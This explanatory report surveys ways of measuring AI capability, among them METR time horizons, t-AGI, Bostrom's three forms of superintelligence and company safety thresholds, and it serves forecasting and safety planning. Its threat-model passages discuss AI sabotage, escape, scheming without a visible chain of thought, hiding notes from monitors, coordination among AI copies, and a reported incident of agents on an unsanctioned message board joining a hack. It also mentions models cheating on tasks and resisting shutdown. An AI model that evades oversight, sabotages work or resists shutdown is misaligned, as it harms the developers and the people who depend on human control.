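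A company could also leave its agents running over a holiday and see how far they got before a person had to step in. This test would cost little, but it would overstate how much the agents can do without people, because people would have chosen the projects and prepared the instructions before they left.

### What GovAI would measure instead

The comparison of teams is one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. They think no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend using several together to make up for each one's faults. These five bear most directly on how much research runs without people.

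| Metric | What a company would report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | how far AI shapes choices such as which training runs to start | staff describe their own behaviour |
| Researchers' time | hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | staff may dislike the software and work around it |
| Headcount | number and seniority of researchers | companies also cut staff to save money |
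| Capital share | computing costs as a share of all AI R&D spending | it rises whenever the company buys more chips |
| Permission lists | what AI may do without human approval | a long list may show carelessness and not ability |

Chan and colleagues suggest headcount as one feasible starting point for outsiders, using public sources. Capital share is probably the weakest of the five measures. A company that spent $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else would have a capital share of 90%, and doubling its computing budget without automating anything would raise that to about 95%. Permission lists are closer to what a threat model needs, because an AI that can change production code without approval has an opportunity for sabotage whether it does 5% of the company's work or 50%.

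Several of the other metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by freeing their time and giving them better tools. An automation index would not show whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

Anthropic reported that in August it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, with an automatic monitor checking every action before it happened. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

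A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Chan and colleagues also have a metric for how much the monitor catches, which Anthropic's figures don't measure. Testers would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or plant hidden flaws, and count how often the company's normal checks caught it. Chan and colleagues rate this as fairly hard to do because it needs a realistic copy of the company's working environment. It also would not show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions.

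Companies have reasons to withhold most of these measurements. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and leave out weak ones, and so recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. If those evaluators rated a sample of the index's tasks without Claude, they could report how far Claude's ratings differ from theirs.

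## Levels set by how long a task AI can finish

Only the AI companies have the records needed to measure how much of AI research runs without people. An outsider with access to a model can ask the simpler question of how long a task the model can finish on its own, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

### t-AGI

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) proposed replacing the single AGI threshold with a continuous scale. A t-AGI outperforms, on most cognitive tasks, most human experts who are given time *t* per task.

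| Level | Examples of what it must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1-second AGI | answer trivia, recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1-minute AGI | answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, justify an opinion |
| 1-hour AGI | sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1-day AGI | negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
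| 1-month AGI | found a startup, write an operating system, make scientific discoveries |
| 1-year AGI | basically everything |

The time limit applies to the people, not the AI, and Ngo also sets aside how much computing power the AI uses. He stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts. A reader objected that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, and that people would still have a place in the economy if AI could not learn professions that don't exist yet.

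The scale also extends to groups of people. A (t, n)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very hard, even for people. For a language model, a longer task also moves further from its training data, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time. In 2023 he thought the best systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. He guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, but called this guess "very haphazard". Another reader expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because an AI that could do nearly all half-hour tasks would speed up research on its successor.

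The strongest objection came from a reader who had helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of puzzling over the device, he could answer new questions about it almost instantly. He thought that language models might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but would never do a month of original lidar design without new algorithms. Ngo replied that he didn't expect AI to become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise expect. He also thought that AI would be able to write a passable summary much sooner than it could match one an expert had spent a month on.

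### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is narrower than t-AGI. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear measure of success that a computer can check.
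2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.
3. It chooses a harness (the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts) and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks.
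4. It runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating and rescore them.
5. It fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form. If *H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the human time for a task and *k* sets how steeply success falls, then

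odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures make *k* about 0.59, and the same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

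The choice of success rate can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, more than doubled the 50% horizon but added only two minutes to the 80% horizon. METR considers the two trends very similar, but that judgment covers the whole series of models, and the two horizons can grow at different rates from one release to the next.

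A 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running the model again after a failure often wouldn't help.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR replaced its first suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The 50% horizons below all come from it.

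| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026) and predate a March correction that cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The new suite also changed the estimates for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

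The trend matters more to forecasters than any single value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Switching to the new suite lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

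These rates lead to quite different dates. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, requires nearly three and a half doublings. That would take ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and two years if it doubles every seven months.

The estimates after Mythos Preview are much less clear. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR called none of them robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and time horizons would take well over a year to grow that much at METR's fastest rate.

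Few tasks in the suite are longer than 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, a handful of results determine where the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours even for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none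 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether the units are equal

A time horizon is stated in hours, but those hours depend on the people METR timed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as one skilled person's time typically differs from another's.

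METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Allowing for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short, which could change the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be an equal step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.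 Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart is good evidence that horizons are growing exponentially, but weaker evidence that ability is growing exponentially.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Horizons also vary with the kind of task, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similarly exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed in length.

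Greenblatt found an especially large gap between types of task in early 2026. He estimated that AIs' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, although he had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed a half to a third as long as on the suite. A model with a 12-hour horizon on the suite might therefore have a horizon of six working weeks on the easily checked tasks but only four to six hours on an AI company's everyday work.

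Easy checking helps AI finish longer tasks in two ways. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on easily checked tasks, because a computer can score each attempt. The model can also check its own work by writing a large set of tests, changing the program, running the tests and trying again, so it can repair bad decisions before they ruin the project. In two large software projects, Greenblatt's AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. In an AI research task that depended on finding good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. He also expected the horizon at 90% success to be hours or days even on easily checked tasks.

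A reader of Greenblatt's post wondered whether the large projects were really long tasks, since a big team of people who knew little about the project could have done them in relay, each picking one failing test and fixing it. The reader suggested measuring the projects by how long each person in the relay would need, and guessed a few days or a week. METR similarly treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that even a horizon this short could have large effects, because AI that could do anything a relay of people could do in one-week shifts might speed up AI research a lot.

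METR's suite falls between the two extremes, since a computer can mark all of its tasks. METR says these tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. Its researchers found that AI performance drops substantially when they judge the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically.

Company data suggest the drop is large. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for running models.

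Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's percentages gives a rough comparison. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far below the 12 hours or more that the best models had on METR's suite in the spring. It still doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, though these estimates extrapolate the curve well below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. So he seems to be right that horizons in real research are shorter than METR's chart suggests and that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than forecast, but the 50% trend holds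 up fairly well even on messy tasks.

### The case for using it in threat models

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure gives forecasters one number with several years of history, which levels such as "Expert AGI" and "Reasoner" lack. Kokotajlo can therefore require a one-year horizon at 80% success for his automated coder and estimate when the trend will reach it.

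The time horizon also measures whether an AI can keep working through a long task, which some threat models require. An escaped AI, for example, would have to keep itself running without help, perhaps for weeks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that AI agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. An AI that knows how to do every part of an escape could therefore still fail partway through. A short horizon is some reassurance, and evaluators can measure it before anyone has to run an escape test.

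Greenblatt doubts that task length is the right thing to measure, and in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* he says he doesn't want everybody's vocabulary to assume that it is the key variable. He also had little feel for what the different levels of t-AGI would be like, which one AI had reached, or how anyone would measure it even in principle. METR's method addresses the measurement problem, but only for software. Greenblatt's own rough conversion equated a 3x AI with a 4-hour AGI, but at the start of 2026, when METR's horizons had already passed four hours, he thought AI was speeding up research engineering only 1.4 times.

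The relay argument also weakens the reassurance. If an AI can leave good notes for its successors, a series of short jobs can add up to a long project, and a model with a one-day horizon might keep an escape going for months. That depends on whether the work splits into pieces and whether each copy can easily repair the previous one's mistakes.

METR says an 8-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can finish, not how long it can act alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. METR also says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whatever a professional does in a day. Its human testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, while an experienced employee already knows the project and would get much more done in the same time. An AI that has worked inside its developer's code for months might have some of that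 advantage too, in which case a test on unfamiliar tasks would understate how much sabotage it could do.

### Long covert plans

Software tasks come with instructions and a way to check the result, but an AI that secretly meant to harm its developer would have neither. It would have to judge for itself whether its plan was working, while people watched for signs of trouble and might change their defences. One failure might expose it, so it mostly couldn't use the trial and error that makes software horizons so long. A week-long horizon on software is therefore probably weak evidence that an AI could sustain a week-long deception. METR's results on tasks that need judgment also suggest this.

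Sabotage may not need a long plan, though. Planting a single flaw in a program can take minutes, and an AI that does its assigned work well has plenty of opportunities. It needs a very low chance of getting caught each time, so a 50% success rate is the wrong standard. The 99% horizon would be closer, but METR cannot measure it.

Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, so a model hiding a plan might also have to work it out without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that OpenAI's model can finish half the time under that restriction. This 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes, on mathematics alone. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass 7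 minutes by 2028.

This horizon is probably a better guide than the software horizon for an AI that schemes without writing out its reasoning, and it is much shorter. It isn't an upper limit, because a model could think through a plan in small pieces over many steps, or hide notes to itself in ordinary work. The tests also have little room left to measure stronger models, because GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum. METR had the same problem at 16 hours.

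## Superintelligence by speed, by numbers and by quality

A time horizon compares a model with one skilled person at a time, while Ngo's top level is an AI that beats all 8 billion people working together for a year. An AI could reach that level by thinking faster than people, by running as a great many copies, or by being smarter than any person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats these as separate forms of superintelligence. He defines the general term as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, but calls this definition "still quite vague" because very different systems could meet it.

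### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, where "much" means something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a brain) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

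The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes just under half a second, so it would actually feel like an hour and a quarter. He expects fast minds to prefer working with digital objects, or with microscopic tools, since tiny limbs can move faster than large ones. Long-distance communication would also feel slow. Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so for a mind at a million times human speed, a phone call to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as flying there seems to take us.

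A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Companies, universities and countries already solve problems that no single member could, but they fall far short of this. Bostrom says a 50% increase in the world's population wouldn't be enough either. His example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

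A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. We have no example of such a mind, so Bostrom compares humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, but they can't do abstract mathematics, and running an elephant's brain faster would not change that. He also considers people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but have mostly normal abilities otherwise. Ordinary people may similarly lack talents that a differently built mind could have.

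### What each form can do

Bostrom expects speed to help most with long series of steps that must happen in order. A collective superintelligence does best on work that splits into parts people can solve separately and check independently, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. He thinks quality is the most capable form "in some vague sense", because some problems may be too interconnected to split up and too deep for any number of ordinary minds. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*, and suggests that some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy may be similar.

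These claims are about what Bostrom calls direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it is. Indirect reach also includes what it could do after building something better. Each form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so he considers their indirect reaches equal. He notes that ours is equal too if we can eventually build a superintelligence, but any of the three forms could create the other two much sooner than we could create any of them.

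For a threat model, how long a fast mind takes to design a smarter successor matters as much as whether it can. If the design takes a year, the developer has that year to notice, while the mind's only advantage is still speed.

### A year of work at 50 times the speed

Speed and numbers differ even at modest scale. Suppose a project would take one expert a year, or 50 working weeks. It could instead go to one AI copy that is as good as the expert and works at 50 times human speed, or to 50 equally capable copies working at human speed. Either way, the AI supplies 50 times as much thinking per week as the expert.

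If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in order, only one copy can usefully do that part, and the copies share the rest:

time for 50 copies = 50 weeks × [s + (1 − s) ÷ 50]

The single fast copy finishes in a week whatever *s* is, because steps that must be done in order don't slow it down. It does have to wait for physical processes, so the last row of the table includes five weeks of waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory, during which nothing else can proceed.

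| What the year consists of | One copy at 50 times human speed | 50 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| thinking that divides perfectly | 1 week | 1 week |
| thinking, 10% of it in order | 1 week | 5.9 weeks |
| thinking, 50% of it in order | 1 week | 25.5 weeks |
| 5 weeks of waiting, 5 weeks of thinking in order, 40 weeks of thinking that divides | 5.9 weeks | 10.8 weeks |

Even a million copies would need 25 weeks for the third project, so adding more would hardly help. The last project would gain little from more speed, because the cells take five weeks to grow. This fits Greenblatt's view that faster staff are worth much more than extra staff.

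The table favors the 50 copies by leaving out the time they would spend explaining things to each other, but it may also underrate them by leaving out the benefits of variety within a group. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. Fifty copies of the same model may start with little of that variety.

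Neither arrangement is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definitions. A 50-fold speed-up is less than two orders of magnitude, and fifty experts would make up a small department. The number of copies a company could run depends on its computing power, which none of the three definitions mentions.

### How a takeover differs with each form

An account in which "a superintelligence" seizes power leaves open what could stop it, because that depends on whether its advantage is speed, numbers or quality. An AI running at 10,000 times human speed would have almost a week to think in the minute an official takes to find a phone number, so it could have a reply ready for nearly every countermove. But lorries, factories and soldiers would still operate at their usual pace, so it would do best against computer systems. Defenders could slow it down by requiring physical steps, such as turning a valve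 by hand.

Many AIs of ordinary ability could negotiate with thousands of officials at once while others broke into networks or flew drones. They would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret, and any message between them could expose it. Bostrom thinks AIs would have much less trouble with this than people, because a "copy clan" of near-identical programs with the same goal would avoid most of the quarrels that weaken human groups. A billion copies could also merge their memories periodically, so that each would know what any of them had learned in the past hour. Large numbers of AIs can already do damage together without being superintelligent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after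 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

A smarter AI might win with a plan that none of its opponents had considered. Defenders can't list the moves to guard against, so they would have to restrict everything the AI can touch, including things that look harmless.

Sabotage would also differ across the three types of superintelligence. A very fast AI could produce more code than people have time to review. With many AIs, the author and the reviewer of a piece of code might be copies of the same model. A smarter AI might write a flaw that even an honest and careful reviewer would approve.

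A superintelligence of any of the three forms could lack wisdom, which Bostrom distinguishes from intelligence and describes as getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation that can invent almost any technology but fails to take precautions against its own destruction. A collective superintelligence might likewise kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, even if it cared about surviving.

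### Yudkowsky's degrees of ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky grades ability by what it lets a system do, whether it comes from speed, numbers or quality. *Advanced agent properties*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, sets out his terms. In any one domain an AI may be infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient or optimal. An AI can meet a later level without meeting an earlier one. For example, people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a program that plays it optimally is not superhuman.

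An "efficient" agent never makes a mistake that you can predict, much as an ordinary investor can't reliably tell whether a share price is too high or too low. An AI that is efficient relative to the whole of humanity could use and anticipate any tactic a person can think of. Designers of safeguards should therefore assume that an efficient AI will find any way out of the system that someone on their team can think of.

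Beyond this is what Yudkowsky calls cognitive uncontainability, where people can't imagine all the options an AI is considering. In the strong version, they wouldn't recognise its solution even if they saw it, like an 11th-century person looking at plans for an air conditioner. This is the clearest account of what quality superintelligence would mean for a defender. It also suggests the AI's advantage would be smallest in simple, well-understood settings, where there is little left to discover.

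A strongly superhuman AI could win despite a great material disadvantage, as a superhuman Go player can win after giving its opponent a two-stone head start. Arbital's much bolder real-world examples include taking over the stock market in a month with $1,000, and defeating the world's combined armed forces given a protein-making machine and a 72-hour head start. The page offers these as illustrations, without an argument that some level of intelligence would make them possible. Go has fixed rules and no supply lines, so it is weak evidence about wars.

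Arbital defines "superintelligent" more strictly than Bostrom does, as strongly superhuman on *every* cognitive problem. But it also lists abilities that matter however the AI compares with people. An AI that is still bad at law or poetry could have a reason to resist being switched off once it knows that it runs on a computer with an off switch and can plan towards its goals across many subjects. For the escape scenario, knowing whether an AI has these two abilities is more useful than knowing how it ranks against a professor.

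A reader commenting on the page complained that Yudkowsky switches between describing extremely powerful agents and describing systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader wanted control methods that work across the whole range. This seems right, since most of the AIs that developers have to control before superintelligence arrives will have uneven abilities.

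### Do more minds make more discoveries?

Another commenter, on the reading group's notes, disputed the arithmetic of MegaEarth. The commenter argued that if the number of geniuses set the pace of discovery, the world should have far more Mozarts and Einsteins now than it had in the 18th century. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about the same factor by which the number of scientists probably grew. The commenter attributed the fall to how science is organised, because scientists can read only so many papers and most new work goes unnoticed.

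Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described doing a simple experiment early on, then needing a far more complicated one for each new finding. The commenter's argument seems to imply that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged, which the physicist also doubted.

If attention is the bottleneck, AI collectives might largely escape it, because they can read quickly and share what they learn, but if the remaining problems are harder, a million AI scientists would face the same rising difficulty as a million human ones. The commenters couldn't settle which explanation is right, because both fit the same history. A forecast that AI research will speed up because there will be millions of AI researchers relies partly on attention being the bottleneck.

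### Is quality anything more than speed?

Some readers of Bostrom have asked whether a quality superintelligence is just a very fast human, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. The objection is sound in principle, but if a program performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which was Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of it. They could also do this without understanding any of the result. A threat model can therefore treat a strategy that people would need millions of years to find as one they cannot find.

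A more practical doubt is that nobody knows how to measure quality. According to the reading group's notes, a mind can obviously be ten times as fast, but it isn't clear what ten times as smart would mean. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score to show that the idea at least makes sense. The score is an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. It puts every possible agent on one continuous scale with a known upper limit. But the agent at the upper limit is impossible to compute, and the report doesn't use the score literally.

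They also report Neil Lawrence's argument against the assumption that digital minds will think more deeply than people. People take in and give out information very slowly, which forces us to build deep mental models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models, and so may never develop them or may develop different ones. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of our models, though Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

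A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, questions whether superintelligence has to be a mind. It describes AI development that grows into a comprehensive set of services at a superintelligent level, and argues that models based on rational agents lead us to picture intelligence in human terms. A company could then have superhuman abilities in every field without any single system having a plan of its own. People could still misuse the services, but most of the other scenarios would no longer include a scheming AI.

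### A numerical bar for superintelligence

Bostrom deliberately left "much faster" and "vastly" to the reader's judgment, while Genewein and colleagues give a rough number. They require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in at most a tenth of the time. Fixing the year keeps people from qualifying for any level by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Greenblatt fixed his comparison at January 2023 for a similar reason.

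They also considered calling an AI superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference to the result. They rejected this partly because it could set a much higher bar, if people turned out to be very capable with AI's help. The rejected definition is close to Cotra's supremacy, where people only slow the work down.

The bar of tens of thousands of experts combines all three of Bostrom's forms. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they set the bar high so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. That suits their report, which is about how AI might progress beyond human level. Someone planning a defence would have to separate them, because cutting the links between computers might disable a million cooperating copies without affecting a single brilliant one.

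## Thresholds written for one danger at a time

"Superintelligence" describes ability in general, while most threat models need only a few particular abilities. Some writers therefore drop general levels and list the abilities that one danger requires. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in his 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. AI companies do something similar in their safety policies, and promise to act when a threshold is reached.

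### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith considered the danger that AI systems gain power nobody meant them to have until humanity as a whole loses control. He identified three conditions an AI would need to meet for that to happen.

- Advanced capability: the AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
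- Agentic planning: the AI makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- Strategic awareness: the model of the world behind those plans represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their environment.

AlphaFold arguably has advanced capability, but it doesn't plan. A chess program plans, but it models only the game. A chatbot that can explain how coups succeed still lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense if it never uses that knowledge to plan.

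Carlsmith's argument uses all three. An AI that plans and understands power can work out that money, computers and not being switched off would help with almost any objective, and advanced capability makes its attempts to get them dangerous. The AI can have large gaps elsewhere, because it needs advanced capability only on "some set of tasks". Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at 65%. He put the chance of the whole catastrophe by that date at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

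The conditions are harder to check than to use in an argument. Carlsmith gave no test for strategic awareness and no list of the tasks that give a model enough power. He could do without them because he was estimating a probability. A company that has promised to act when a model reaches a capability level needs wording that its testers can apply.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

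| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
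| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | is a superhuman research scientist, or has produced a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough for Critical.

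OpenAI measures how much a model helps with weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Like Greenblatt's January 2023 baseline, this prevents a model from dropping below the threshold merely because other chatbots have become good at chemistry.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each one requires. It calls these minimums Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. The security levels below follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from theft.

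| Level | What it takes to reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
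| Machine-learning research acceleration | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Machine-learning research automation | can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The level closest to Carlsmith's conditions is a tracked one called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning (its ability to work out what would serve a goal) lets it discover useful facts about its own deployment and get around basic oversight. It must do this well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

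Google DeepMind's framework has changed how it handles deception. Version 2.0, of February 2025, had critical levels for deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Version 3.1 merged an exploratory section on misalignment into the section on machine-learning research. Google DeepMind now treats stealth as the point where misalignment risk may begin, and expects the risk to become severe only when a model is also very good at AI research. A stealthy model that isn't yet that good at AI research gets periodic risk assessments, but doesn't need the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) that a critical level would require.

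### Anthropic's thresholds and the same danger in three places

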